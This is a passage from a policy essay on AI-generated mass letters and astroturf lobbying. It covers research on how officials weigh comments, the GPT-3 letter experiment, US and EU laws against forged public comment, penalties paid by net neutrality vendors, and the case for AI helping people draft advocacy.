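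The second reading doesn't require the nonprofits to lie, but it is still a problem for the official. *Astroturf* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) models a firm that secretly pays a friendly group to lobby when it would otherwise have stayed quiet. Suppose an official thinks there is an even chance that a proposed rule would seriously hurt small landlords, and that their association will pay to send a detailed objection only if it would. If an objection arrives, the official can conclude that the harm would be serious. Now suppose a hidden sponsor pays for an objection in half of the cases where the harm would be mild. An objection then implies only a two-in-three chance of serious harm. If the official knows that such payments happen but cannot see them, every association's objection becomes weaker evidence, including those from associations that used their own money.

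Lyon and Maxwell also considered a company that openly pays a group to change its lobbying (a "bear hug") and one that voluntarily limits the harm it does. Like hidden payments, both strategies make lobbying less informative and leave the public decision-maker worse off. If a government clamped down only on hidden payments, sponsors could still influence the same groups in these other ways.

Language models make this route cheaper too. Sympathetic groups are often short of staff time above all, and a sponsor can make up for that for almost nothing by sending a finished comment. This help doesn't appear in the tax forms used in *Hall of Mirrors*, which list a foundation's grants above $5,000, because a drafted comment is not a grant.

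When sponsors use a real organisation instead of invented homeowners, they risk objections from its members. GLAAD, a gay rights group, took money from AT&T and then backed a merger involving the company. When this became public, GLAAD's president and six board members resigned. If officials come to distrust piles of letters, I expect sponsors to take that risk more often, because an endorsement from a known group will be worth more by comparison.

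### Do poorer groups gain more than rich ones?

In the contest model, when both sides pay the same price per letter, each side's share of the letters equals its share of the spending, whatever the price. If a tenants' association spends $2,000 and its landlord spends about $12,000, the association sends 14 percent of the letters whether they cost $10 or 20 cents each. At the lower price, both sides send fifty times as many letters. The model therefore contradicts the argument that free writing should help poor groups most because rich sponsors could always hire writers.

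Lower fixed costs, by contrast, can let the association compete. If planning a campaign and learning how the agency works costs $2,000, the association has nothing left for letters. If a model cuts that cost to $500, the association has $1,500 to spend on letters, which gets it about 12 percent of the total if the landlord adjusts its own spending. That gives the association a small chance of winning, where before it had none.

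The gain is probably larger for groups that want to make an argument than for those that want to show they have many supporters. Among nonprofits that had received corporate grants and ever commented on a federal rule, the median commented on one rule in fourteen years, while Boeing commented on 1,174. A sound objection doesn't need many supporters, but reading a technical rule and drafting the objection takes skilled time that small groups lack. A language model can do much of that work if someone checks the result.

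Poorer groups risk losing an advantage they had for free. A union or neighbourhood group has members who will write letters in their own words, and a company generally doesn't. Hundreds of different, personal letters used to be fairly good evidence of a real membership, because faking them was expensive. Now a sponsor can produce as many for the price of finding names to put on them, and they look no different from letters that members wrote.

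## Do officials act on mass letters, and will they once letters are cheap?

Mass letters seem to do little to change federal rules, and state legislators have grown wary of them too. Personal contact works better. In one experiment, a few dozen phone calls per legislator changed votes, and congressional staff say that individual emails influence their bosses. Language models cast more doubt on the evidence about personal contact than on the evidence about mass letters, because they let a sponsor make a mass mailing look like thousands of personal letters.

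### What agencies do with mass comments

The most detailed evidence comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes its responses to comments on its rules, so researchers can trace what became of each comment. The political scientist Steven Balla and several co-authors collected about 1,000 mass comment campaigns on 21 rules that the EPA proposed between 2012 and 2016. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019), by one of these researchers, summarises an early version of the work. The typical letter was 223 words long. Half the campaigns produced 408 submissions or fewer, but a few huge ones raised the average above 10,000.

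The researchers compared 720 campaigns with 417 comments from companies and organisations, which were often long and technical. The EPA acknowledged 81 percent of the campaigns and 79 percent of the organisations' comments, but it referred to an organisation's comment 14 times on average and to a campaign only three times. The researchers also checked whether each final rule had changed in the way commenters asked on five points, such as which businesses it covered and when it took effect. The changes matched the organisations' requests 42 percent of the time and the campaigns' requests 26 percent of the time.

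Part of that gap may come from what each side wanted. Regulated companies often asked for a later deadline, which is fairly easy to grant, while campaigns by environmental and similar groups mostly asked for stricter rules. A match also doesn't prove that the comment caused the change.

Devin Judge-Lord, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, has a more basic objection in *Policy Influence*. The Sierra Club's lawyers may file a long technical comment on a rule while its digital staff collect form letters to add political weight to the lawyers' arguments. Comparing the two as competitors misses that purpose. So Judge-Lord grouped commenters into coalitions and coded, for a random sample of rules, whether each coalition got what it wanted.

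Even then, there was little evidence that public pressure directly helped a coalition win. It may have helped indirectly, because members of Congress were more likely to get involved in a rule when groups had mobilised the public, and coalitions with more members of Congress behind them won more often. Neither link proves causation, since important rules attract both letters and politicians anyway. The weak direct effect is uncertain too. If groups turn to the public mainly when they expect to lose, their campaigns will look less useful than they are.

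Public-interest groups ran most of the pressure campaigns in Judge-Lord's data, but legislators sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions. A company that buys astroturf letters may therefore gain more from them than an environmental group gains from real ones, because legislators who already side with the company will quote its letters.

Agencies respond to what comments say. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues that commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when a commenter wanted only clearer language, and much less often when the commenter wanted a different policy. *Making Policy About Distributive Justice* (Judge-Lord 2022) compared 13,179 draft rules with their final versions and found that agencies more often changed a rule to address the fair sharing of its costs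 and benefits when groups had raised the issue. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has told several campaigns that a rough tally may show how interested the public is, though the law does not let it decide by counting comments.

### Calls and emails to legislators

Legislators face no such limit and can vote on public feeling alone. In 2011 a Michigan coalition campaigned for a law requiring schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. Bergan, a communication researcher, and his colleague Rick Cole built a randomised experiment into the campaign (Bergan 2015). A consulting firm phoned constituents of randomly chosen legislators, read out a short description of the bill, and connected anyone who agreed to the legislator's office. Grassroots-for-hire firms were already selling this method in the early 1990s.

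Legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill than those in the control group. The firm aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls per legislator. The larger numbers had no detectable additional effect, but Michigan has only 148 legislators, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Bergan's explanation is that state legislators rarely hear from constituents on most issues, so even a few calls are unusual. An earlier Bergan experiment with emails in New Hampshire found a larger effect, about 20 points from roughly three messages per legislator.

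If this holds elsewhere, a sponsor trying to win over twenty state legislators needs a few hundred real callers, and another ten thousand letters would be a waste of money. But Bergan warns that the anti-bullying bill got little press coverage and that the parties had no clear positions on it, so he expects smaller effects on well-known, partisan issues.

Who makes contact also seems to matter. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) ran four experiments in two state legislatures, in which three lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators factual briefings on pending bills. None found a significant effect from the lobbyists' briefings. In one, a legislative staffer also gave the same briefings about veterans' bills, and support rose by about 4 points after adjustment for which bills each legislator had heard about. The other three measured whether legislators tweeted their support, which hardly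 any did, so they could not have shown much. *The Limits of Lobbying* also describes an earlier experiment by another researcher, in which a call from an interest group's employee did not help the group's bill, while there was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

None of the four studies tested letters from constituents, so they do not contradict Bergan. They help explain why a sponsor would pose as constituents, since a message that has no effect when it comes from a lobbyist may work when it seems to come from a voter.

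### Email had already made numbers cheap

The number of messages had lost much of its meaning before language models existed, because a group with an email list can send 10,000 messages for about the same cost as 100. Cluverius (2017), in *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, argued that a large number of messages therefore no longer shows how much constituents care, and that legislators rely instead on whether they trust the source. In a survey of state legislators, the number of messages made no difference to how they responded on prominent issues, while on less prominent ones, more messages made them respond less favourably. The survey recorded what legislators told a researcher, not how they voted, but its results fit Bergan's finding that calls beyond the first couple of dozen had no additional effect.

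Groups that advise campaigners have reached similar conclusions. The Congressional Management Foundation's *More Research Demonstrates the Ineffectiveness of Mass Email Campaigns to Congress* describes a clear trend of identical form emails becoming less effective. Public Citizen's *Personalized emails are key to boosting grassroots influence* cites a survey in which 88 percent of congressional staff said personalised emails influence the lawmakers they work for. Staff have an obvious reason to say that constituents matter. Still, the advice to campaigners for years has been to get supporters to write in their own words, which was hard to arrange in bulk before language models.

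### The GPT-3 experiment

In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether legislators would treat machine-written letters as real ones, as they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Undergraduates wrote letters from the left and the right on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's best model, on these letters and had it write new ones. They then used a program to send 32,398 emails to 7,132 state legislators, almost every one in the country, alternating between the students' letters and the model's.

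The researchers sent each legislator four or five emails, one every other day. To choose a pace that would not look like spam, they first phoned about 30 offices in seven states and asked how much email they got, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*.

*Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (2023) reports that legislators replied to 15.4 percent of the letters written by a language model (about 2,500 replies) and 17.3 percent of those written by students (about 2,800). The rates were almost identical on gun control and health care. The model's rate was slightly higher on education, though chance could explain the difference, and about 4 points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

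With about 16,000 letters of each kind, an overall gap of 2 points would rarely arise by chance, so a few offices probably noticed something. Some told the researchers what they had noticed. One letter came from a Rebecca Johnson who described herself as a single father. Others were bland, lacked local detail or argued against their own position. A sponsor could have removed most of these faults by having someone read the letters, and models in late 2026 seldom make them.

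The experiment measured replies, not votes. An office may answer every email and still ignore them all when the bill comes up, or it may send only automatic acknowledgements. The students also wrote their letters on request, so neither set of letters came from constituents writing on their own. Each office received only four or five emails, so the results do not show how it would react to 5,000. They do show that a 2020 model could already write emails that the people who open the mail did not screen out.

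Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a newer model. Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025), in *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, ask the related question of whether knowing that campaigns may use AI changes how the public thinks about taking part. A repeat would be harder to interpret now because offices can use the same tools, and if software drafts an answer to everything, a reply no longer shows that an office found the letter convincing. Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023) had 120 people play the part of legislative staff and answer constituents' emails using AI suggestions. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* reports experiments in which AI-assisted replies increased constituents' trust.

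In 2023, Kreps argued optimistically that the move from handwritten letters to email was a bigger change than the move from online templates to GPT-3. That is probably right about the number of letters, since email had already made them cheap to send. It is less convincing for letters that look individually written, which templates never produced.

### What a flood of letters tells an official

A costly signal is an action that gives observers evidence that someone cares, because people who care little would not spend the time, money or effort it takes. Spending an evening writing to an air-quality board is a costly signal, but clicking "send" on a prepared letter hardly is.

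Suppose an official thinks opposition to a rule is equally likely to be widespread or confined to a few people. Suppose also that, when letters take effort to write, widespread opposition produces a flood of individually written letters 80 percent of the time, while narrow opposition does so only 10 percent of the time because somebody would have to pay a lot of writers. In 100 such disputes, 50 would have widespread opposition, and 40 of those would bring a flood. The other 50 would bring 5 floods. An official who sees a flood should therefore raise the probability that opposition is widespread from 50 to 89 percent (40 of 45).

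Now suppose letters are cheap enough that sponsors can produce a flood in 70 percent of the disputes where opposition is narrow. Widespread opposition still produces 40 floods, but narrow opposition now produces 35. Since only 40 of the 75 floods reflect widespread opposition, a flood should raise the official's belief that opposition is widespread to just 53 percent.

The absence of a flood also becomes weaker evidence against widespread opposition. In the first case, 10 of the 55 disputes without a flood had widespread opposition, so when no flood arrived, the official's belief that opposition was widespread fell to 18 percent. In the second case, 10 of 25 did, so it falls only to 40 percent. Someone who judged every dispute by whether a flood arrived would be right 85 times out of 100 in the first case and 55 times in the second, slightly better than a coin toss.

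The 70 percent is a deliberately harsh assumption, because in many disputes no sponsor cares enough to pay, and real signers still cost money to find. If sponsors faked a flood in only 30 percent of the narrow cases, the official's belief after a flood would be 73 percent.

The people who wrote genuine letters lose the most. Their letters took as much effort as before but move the official by 3 points instead of 39. A sponsor facing a real movement benefits without sending any letters, because an official who doubts all mail will also doubt the neighbours who oppose the sponsor. The sponsor therefore has a reason to suggest that its opponents' letters are fake, even without evidence.

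All this assumes that officials know how cheap letters have become. Until they do, a mass of fake letters gets the same 89 percent that a mass of real ones used to get, so early users of the technology gain the most.

### The same problem in job applications

Employers have already faced a similar change. On Freelancer.com, people post small jobs and workers bid for them with a short written proposal and a price. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied the site's coding jobs before and after language models spread. They used a model to score how closely each proposal addressed the particular job, and the site's click records to measure how long each worker had spent on the application.

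Before language models, workers who spent longer on their proposals tailored them better and were more likely to finish the job successfully if hired. Employers valued this tailoring. A proposal one standard deviation better tailored than average improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, on a site where most bids ran from $30 to $250. Workers spent less than two minutes on a proposal on average, so even a small effort can make a signal useful if careless people won't make it.

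By spring 2024 the same improvement was worth only about $15, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job. Galdin and Silbert simulated the market without written proposals to see what would happen if they became useless. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often, though in reality proposals still carried some information. The simulated employers were barely worse off because wages fell by 5 percent, which made up for the weaker hires, but an official misled by fake letters gets no such compensation.

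In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same site around April 2023, when it gave some workers a button that wrote their proposals for them. The correlation between tailoring a proposal and getting a response from the employer fell by 52 percent, starting within a month, and the drop was larger among experienced employers. The correlation also fell for proposals written without the button, because employers could not tell the two kinds apart and discounted both. Officials would discount genuine letters for the same reason.

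Employers also began to rely more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with responses rose by 22 percent. Cui and colleagues note that this may favour established workers over newcomers. Legislators do much the same when they judge mail by whether they trust the sender, as Cluverius describes. They will still listen to a long-established union but may ignore a tenants' group that formed last month.

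Officials will probably adjust more slowly than the employers did, because an employer finds out within weeks whether a worker did the job, while an air district may never find out whether a letter was real. When the Los Angeles district tried to find out, hardly anyone answered. Without that feedback, some offices will trust letters for too long and others will dismiss all of them after one scandal.

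### Sorting letters with software

An agency can read mass mail as cheaply as a sponsor can write it. At the late-2026 prices used earlier, a model could read 20,000 letters of 250 words for anywhere from under a dollar to about $66. The model can also group letters by argument instead of wording, reducing 20,000 different letters based on one set of talking points to a short list of points with a count beside each.

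The risk falls on people with something unusual to say. If a plumber writes that the required heat pumps do not fit in the closets of older apartment buildings, the software may file the letter under "cost and inconvenience", and nobody at the agency will learn about the problem. Staff could guard against this by reading every letter that fits no group and a random sample from each group. At a minute per letter, one person could read 400 in about seven hours.

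Using software to detect machine-written letters is less promising. Brookings reports that detection tools are now close to 90 percent accurate. Suppose a model wrote 2,000 of 10,000 letters and a detector classifies 90 percent of each kind correctly. It flags 1,800 of the model's letters and 800 written by people, so people wrote almost a third of the flagged letters. A person with little English may also have used a model to express an honest opinion. Throwing out such letters would punish people for getting the kind of writing help that companies have always paid for.

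### Weighing arguments instead of numbers

Agencies could stop counting letters altogether, and the law already encourages this. A draft recommendation from the body that advises federal agencies on their procedures, which Judge-Lord quotes, says effective comments give "reasons rather than just reactions". Under that standard, letters that repeat a point already made add nothing, however many there are.

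The drawback is that most people have no new technical point to make, only a preference or an experience like their neighbours'. The Center for Progressive Reform, a research group that favours stronger regulation, argues that agencies should not dismiss a comment because an advocacy group suggested its wording. The comment still conveys the individual's views, the group argues, and wealthy companies also pay for professional drafting. Mendelson (2012) points out in *Rulemaking, Democracy, and Torrents of E-Mail* that supporters of the comment process also defend it as democratic. That defence is harder to make if agencies ignore ordinary people's preferences.

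Judging letters by their arguments also doesn't protect an agency's time. Models can write technical objections as easily as personal stories, and courts expect the agency to answer the significant ones. If a sponsor files 500 machine-written objections and a specialist needs four hours to check each, the work takes 2,000 hours, about a year for one employee. The staff can't skip them, because a single sound objection could matter in court.

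Legislators differ because part of their job is finding out what voters want. They need to know how many people hold a view as well as why.

### Checking who signed

Identity checks target the fakes directly, and even an imperfect check can help a lot. In the worked example, if a check stopped half of the fake floods, sponsors could produce one in 35 percent of the narrow cases instead of 70, and the official's belief after a flood would recover from 53 to 70 percent.

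An agency can email each signer a confirmation link, but someone who invents a signer can also set up an email address for them. For a stricter check, the agency can ask for a government ID number or send a code by post. Each step loses some genuine people, who give up halfway, have no ID to hand or do not trust the agency with it. A worker who wants to criticise an employer's safety record, or an immigrant with an uncertain legal status, has good reason not to identify themselves. Well-organised campaigns can help their supporters through the process, but people writing on their own initiative have no such help.

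Checking a random sample of signers is less work for everyone, but only about 3 percent of the people the Los Angeles district contacted replied. At that rate, contacting 400 people would bring about 12 answers. An agency could do better by warning people on the comment form that it may call to confirm, and by giving little weight to a campaign if it cannot reach most of the signers. It would then give some honest campaigns too little weight, because many people never answer calls from unknown numbers.

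No identity check would stop letters like those in Knox County, whose signers seem to have been real.

### Hearings and surveys

Kreps and Kriner recommend that legislators hold more town meetings and rely more on district polls. Attending a meeting takes time, so it shows that people care, and officials can question speakers. Meetings also exclude anyone who is working at that hour, cannot find childcare or lives two hours away. About 250 people joined the Los Angeles meeting on gas heaters, in a district of more than 17 million. Sponsors can also fill seats with employees or hired protesters. Telephone town halls, which are large conference calls between constituents and their representative, remove the need to travel. *Constituent Communication Through Telephone Town Halls* (Abernathy, Esterling and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment on them with members of Congress.

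Random surveys, like the poll that the British government cited on vaping, are the hardest to manipulate because a sponsor cannot volunteer to answer. But ordinary people cannot volunteer either. In a district the size of Los Angeles's, a survey of 1,000 people would reach one resident in 17,000, so it would almost certainly miss any particular tenant with strong views. Many of the people it did reach would never have thought about heat pumps. An official can ask respondents how strongly they feel, but answering "very strongly" takes no effort. Judge-Lord adds that existing polls don't cover many of the questions that come up in rulemaking, so an agency would usually have to commission its own.

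A survey helps only legislators who are willing to read it, while a letter reaches even those who did not ask to hear from the public. *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla, 2018) reports a field experiment in which most state legislators did not care about learning what the public thought, and misjudged their constituents' views as a result.

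## What does the law forbid, and does it deter?

US law usually forbids astroturf campaigns from using real people's names without consent, forbids them from inventing people in some settings, and mostly allows them to hide their sponsors. California passed two laws against fake public comment in 2026, but neither would have done much about the campaigns that prompted them. In the net neutrality case, the fines per fake message came to less than the sponsor had paid for each message.

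### Federal law

Section 1001 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement in a matter before the federal government, punishable by up to five years in prison. Someone who files a comment with an agency in the name of a person who never agreed to it probably breaks this law and may also commit identity theft. Invented names are harder to prosecute because agencies accept anonymous comments. A nurse who comments as "Jane Smith" to avoid trouble at work has not deceived the agency about anything important, but a sponsor who invents ten thousand nurses has.

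"Materially" means that the statement was capable of influencing an official's decision, whether or not it did. A court would therefore probably reject a defendant's argument that a false name on one more letter could not have mattered because agencies say they do not count comments.

Section 1001 has a larger gap for Congress, where it covers only formal investigations and administrative matters such as claims for payment. It probably did not cover the half-million fake letters that the broadband campaign sent to Congress, although it did cover the fake comments to the FCC.

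No general federal law requires a sponsor to disclose that it paid for grassroots lobbying. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers people paid to contact officials directly and exempts comments that answer an agency's published request. In 2007 the Senate removed from an ethics bill a provision that would have extended disclosure requirements to paid grassroots campaigns. Sponsors acting for foreign interests may have to register under a separate law.

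In June 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, adopted a recommendation on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. Steven Balla, who studied mass campaigns at the EPA, co-wrote the report behind it. The Conference suggested that agencies use software to group identical comments, post one example with a count, and let people request the removal of comments filed falsely in their names. Removal on request would have helped the people whose names stayed on the FCC's website for a year. But the recommendation is not binding, and it doesn't settle how much weight a mass comment deserves. Software that groups identical text also helps much less when a model has worded every letter differently.

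In 2024 the House passed the Comment Integrity and Management Act, which would have required agencies to check whether a human had submitted each electronic comment, but the Senate did not pass it before the congressional term ended.

### California's ban on faked support

California has barred lobbyists from creating a false appearance of public support or opposition since 1974, when voters approved the Political Reform Act after Watergate. Lobbyists also may not send officials messages in the name of an invented person, or of a real person who has not consented. The legislature extended the ban to lobbying firms in 1985, but their clients could still do these things if no lobbyist was directly involved, according to the Assembly Committee on Elections' *AB 1736* (2026), a staff analysis of the bill that closed this gap.

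Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1736 on 13 July 2026. It adds "lobbyist employers", meaning anyone who employs a lobbyist or hires a lobbying firm. In *Legislative Update*, Nakano (2026) reported to the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), the state agency that enforces the Act, that both houses passed the bill with no votes against and that it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

The extension could matter most for sponsors who prefer not to know whether their contractors forge messages. The ban covers anyone who "causes" a forged message and does not mention knowledge, although the Act reserves criminal conviction for knowing or wilful violations. The FPPC could therefore try to fine a company that did not know its contractor had forged letters, but it would have to show that buying the service amounted to causing the forgery.

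The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1736* (2026), bans conduct by a "lobbying employer", whereas the Act defines the term "lobbyist employer". A court would probably treat this as a drafting slip, but a defendant facing a criminal charge would be sure to raise it.

AB 1736 would not have applied to the emails about gas heaters in Los Angeles, even if every one was forged. The ban on faking support covers "legislative or administrative action", and the definitions in LegalFina's *Section § 82000* limit administrative action to state agencies. The South Coast air district is a regional body, which the Act treats as local government. The ban on false names also protects candidates for state office, so it might have covered an email to a board member who was running for the legislature. If the same 20,000 emails had gone to the state's Air Resources Board, both bans would have applied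 to any lobbyist employer behind them.

The letters about the Paramount merger went to a protected official, because the attorney general is an elected state officer. But Neighbors for Strong Communities, the nonprofit that organised them, is not known to employ a lobbyist. The Intercept reported that one of its directors, Tanner Kelly, was a registered California lobbyist in 2025, but that does not make the group a lobbyist employer in 2026. The ban on faking support probably would not apply anyway, because the group wanted the attorney general to drop a lawsuit, which is neither legislation nor state rulemaking. That leaves the ban on using names without consent, but in the version of the group's software that Rachel Antell tested, it was left to the signer to send each letter.

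The ban therefore doesn't cover a nonprofit that employs no lobbyist, even if it lobbies the state legislature. FPPC's *Lobbying Rules* describes a California category for such groups, called "$5,000 filers". They pay no lobbyist but spend at least $5,000 in a quarter to influence state action, for example on mailings that urge people to contact officials. They must report this spending, which is more than federal law requires. The legislature could have extended the ban to them but did not.

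AB 1736 also left a gap for invented stories. A separate clause forbids lobbyists and lobbying firms from deceiving officials about material facts, but the bill did not extend that clause to their employers. If a company's software writes a false story of hardship for a real, consenting signer, the company could argue that it faked neither the person nor the support.

### When software counts as a member of the public

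Newsom signed the second law, SB 1159, on 30 September 2026. It changes who can take part in public proceedings. In seven California statutes, including those on open meetings, public records, state rulemaking and environmental review, words such as "person" and "member of the public" no longer include AI systems, autonomous agents or robots. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises this as requiring comments at local meetings to come from real people.

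This may not change anything, since the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) points out that no agency was treating AI as a person in the first place. The committee's amendments added a more useful section, which forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a natural person contacted a government agency. It covers stolen names and invented people and, unlike AB 1736, applies to local agencies and to any sponsor or vendor. But the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) lists no penalty for breaking it. Prosecutors could probably use California's unfair competition law, which lets them seek up to $2,500 for each unlawful business act.

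The section applies only if the forger used AI. CiviClick denies using it in the Los Angeles campaign. A vendor that put stolen names under one copied letter, as the net neutrality firms did, would not break the new rule. This is odd, because the residents of Los Angeles and the Bay Area who complained were objecting to the use of their names, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote the letters.

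A person who sends a letter drafted by a model breaks neither part of SB 1159. The text expressly allows people to use AI for their own dealings with an agency, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". One letter about one merger clearly qualifies. A false detail in the letter does not change this, because the new section forbids lying about whether a person took part, and a real person did. The letters in Tennessee and the merger campaign would therefore be lawful under SB 1159 even if the software had invented much of their content.

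The exemption would also cover a Californian who used an AI tool to write objections to one building, although the legislature cited such tools as an example of the danger. The findings in SB 1159 mention British platforms that generate planning objections, and the committee names one, Objector. It reads a planning application, ranks the possible grounds for objection, and writes letters and speeches for the user. Hannah and Paul George of Kent designed it after spending hundreds of hours opposing a development near their home.

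### Objections to SB 1159

Cities, counties and the Bay Area air district supported the bill, and no legislator voted against it on the floor of either house. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed it. They argued that officials would have no clear criteria for deciding which comments came from people, and could decide accurately only by questioning the commenters. The state's open meetings law for local government lets speakers use an alias and withhold their address. The First Amendment Coalition worried that a city could ignore a records request by declaring the requester an AI. It also worried about journalists and researchers who use software to send the same request to many agencies.

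The committee's amendments partly address this by protecting personal use. They do not help a reporter who sends 400 requests, because nobody knows what volume counts as ordinary. An agency that dislikes the requests now has a new argument for refusing them. The groups also said that agencies could already narrow burdensome requests. That seems a fair point about records requests, but it does not help with forged comments.

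The law lets agencies use a "disclosure verification tool" to detect AI, but this may be of little use for letters. According to the committee, the state's AI Transparency Act requires large developers to offer tools that recognise audio, images and video generated by their own systems. This requirement does not cover text.

### Europe

The European Union places duties on the sponsor and the developer. Its regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, covers paid messages designed to influence elections or a legislative or regulatory process. Advertisements must name their sponsor, and fines can reach 6 percent of annual turnover. A heating company that paid for advertisements asking Germans to write to a regulator about boilers would have to put its name on them. The letters people sent in response would need no label, so the regulator might still not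 know that the company had prompted them.

The EU's AI Act adds transparency duties for software, scheduled to apply from August 2026. A chatbot, including a text-message agent that recruits signers, would have to tell people they are talking to AI unless this is obvious. Developers must also make generated text detectable by machine, which is why Anthropic is adding a watermark. The Act requires a visible notice on some published text about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility. A letter to an official may not count as published, but if it does, a signer who reads the draft and sends it could probably rely on that exception.

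### What the First Amendment protects

Free speech law leaves the most room for rules against forgery, because nobody has a right to sign a stranger's name. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, but the justices distinguished it from laws against lying to government officials.

Rules that make every commenter prove their identity are much more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. Ohio fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax, and in 1995 the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment protected the anonymity of such leaflets. An agency could reply that it is running its own proceeding, not policing leaflets. It could also cite a 2010 ruling that Washington State could generally release the names of people who had signed a referendum petition. But those people had chosen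 to take part in making law, and the Court left room for exceptions where disclosure would bring threats. An agency that excluded all anonymous comments would therefore risk a lawsuit.

The constitutional case for requiring sponsor disclosure is weaker than the case for banning forgery but stronger than the case for banning anonymity. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Court upheld an earlier federal lobbying law that it read as covering an "artificially stimulated letter campaign". Congress replaced that law with the narrower one of 1995, so the lack of a federal rule against hidden sponsors looks more like a political choice than a constitutional requirement. Courts have since become more protective of donors. In 2021 the Court struck down California's demand that charities give the state the names of their major donors, in a case brought by the foundation linked to Americans for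 Prosperity. A duty to name whoever paid for a particular campaign has a better chance in court, because it would cover only what officials need to interpret the letters.

### What the net neutrality firms paid

In May 2021 James announced settlements with Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media for a total of $4.4 million. A second round in May 2023, with LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient, brought $615,000. The firms also had to change their future advocacy work, chiefly by getting people's express consent before using their names. The comments dated from 2017, so the first penalties came more than three years after the FCC voted.

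The broadband companies paid no penalty because investigators had no direct evidence that they knew of the fraud. Yet according to James's office, broadband money funded three astroturfing efforts, and all three resulted in fraud. The companies had several chances to discover it, but James's office did not treat their failure to look as a violation.

Fluent's share of the settlement was $3.7 million, or about 77 cents for each of its 4.8 million FCC comments. The whole chain of contractors received only 49 cents per comment, so Fluent probably lost money on the job. But the settlement also covered its other campaigns, and its share was only about 1.2 percent of its 2020 revenue of roughly $311 million. The six firms' penalties totaled about $5 million, or about 39 cents for each of the roughly 13 million fake comments, letters and signatures that investigators had identified, including those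 from other campaigns.

### When does forging letters pay?

A vendor that has promised 20,000 letters for a fixed fee saves about $56,200 by inventing the signers. Forgery is profitable if that saving exceeds the penalty multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. The table gives the probability at which forgery stops being profitable.

| Penalty | Total for 20,000 letters | Chance needed to deter |
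|---|---|---|
| One fine of $2,000 | $2,000 | Does not deter even if certain |
| 39 cents a letter, the New York average | $7,800 | Does not deter even if certain |
| 77 cents a letter, as Fluent paid | $15,400 | Does not deter even if certain |
| $5,000 for each of 20 signers who complain | $100,000 | 56 percent |
| $5,000 for every letter | $100 million | About 1 in 1,800 |

The $2,000 comes from the only enforcement action in the FPPC's records under California's ban before AB 1736. In 2012 a lobbying firm and a lobbyist paid that penalty for a message to the legislature on behalf of a coalition that did not exist. The $5,000 is the most the FPPC can charge for one violation, so the total penalty depends heavily on whether it counts a campaign as one violation or as 20,000. It would have to prove each violation, so the row with 20 complaining signers seems the most realistic of the harsher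 cases.

The calculation leaves out a vendor's risk of losing clients and the small risk of prison. Those risks are probably the main deterrent for an established consultancy. They matter less to a small advertising firm that is little known outside the trade, or to one that can close and reopen under another name.

Unique text reduces the chance of getting caught. Suppose, using invented numbers, that repeated wording arouses suspicion in half of all large forged campaigns, complaints from supposed signers independently do so in a fifth, and half of the suspicious cases end in a penalty. A campaign then avoids suspicion 40 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.8), so 60 percent of campaigns look suspicious and 30 percent end in a penalty. If the text is unique, only complaints arouse suspicion, so 20 percent look suspicious and 10 percent end in a penalty. The penalty needed to deter the vendor in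 the table therefore rises from about $187,000 to $562,000.

The drop would be smaller in a famous dispute, where journalists and volunteers contact signers whatever the letters look like, than in an obscure one, where only repeated wording would have prompted anyone to look. If the vendor invents people instead of stealing names, there may be nobody to complain.

Larger fines on vendors would still not penalize the sponsor, who has the most to gain and, on the New York precedent, is safe as long as it can say it did not know. A legal duty to confirm consent would remove that excuse, and sponsors could meet it cheaply by texting each signer.

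## Which bulk advocacy requests are legitimate?

The legal test is mostly whether a real person agreed to send a letter. A letter can pass that test and still mislead the official who reads it, as Rachel Antell's draft about the Paramount merger would have done if she had sent it. Companies that supply language models therefore need a broader test for bulk advocacy requests, meaning requests for a model to write many letters, comments or posts that take one side of an issue and will go out under many people's names. A good test is whether the letters will give readers an accurate impression of the people behind them.

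### The case for helping people write

Most people never comment on a regulation, and those who try are competing with lawyers who do it for a living. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* gives the example of someone who supports a safety rule on fireworks because the noise frightens small children and pets. A chatbot can turn that concern into an organised comment. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026) that the rich have always hired people to do this, and that everyone else should have the same help. If models refused, a landlord could still use its lawyers, while its tenants would lose the only drafting help they can afford.

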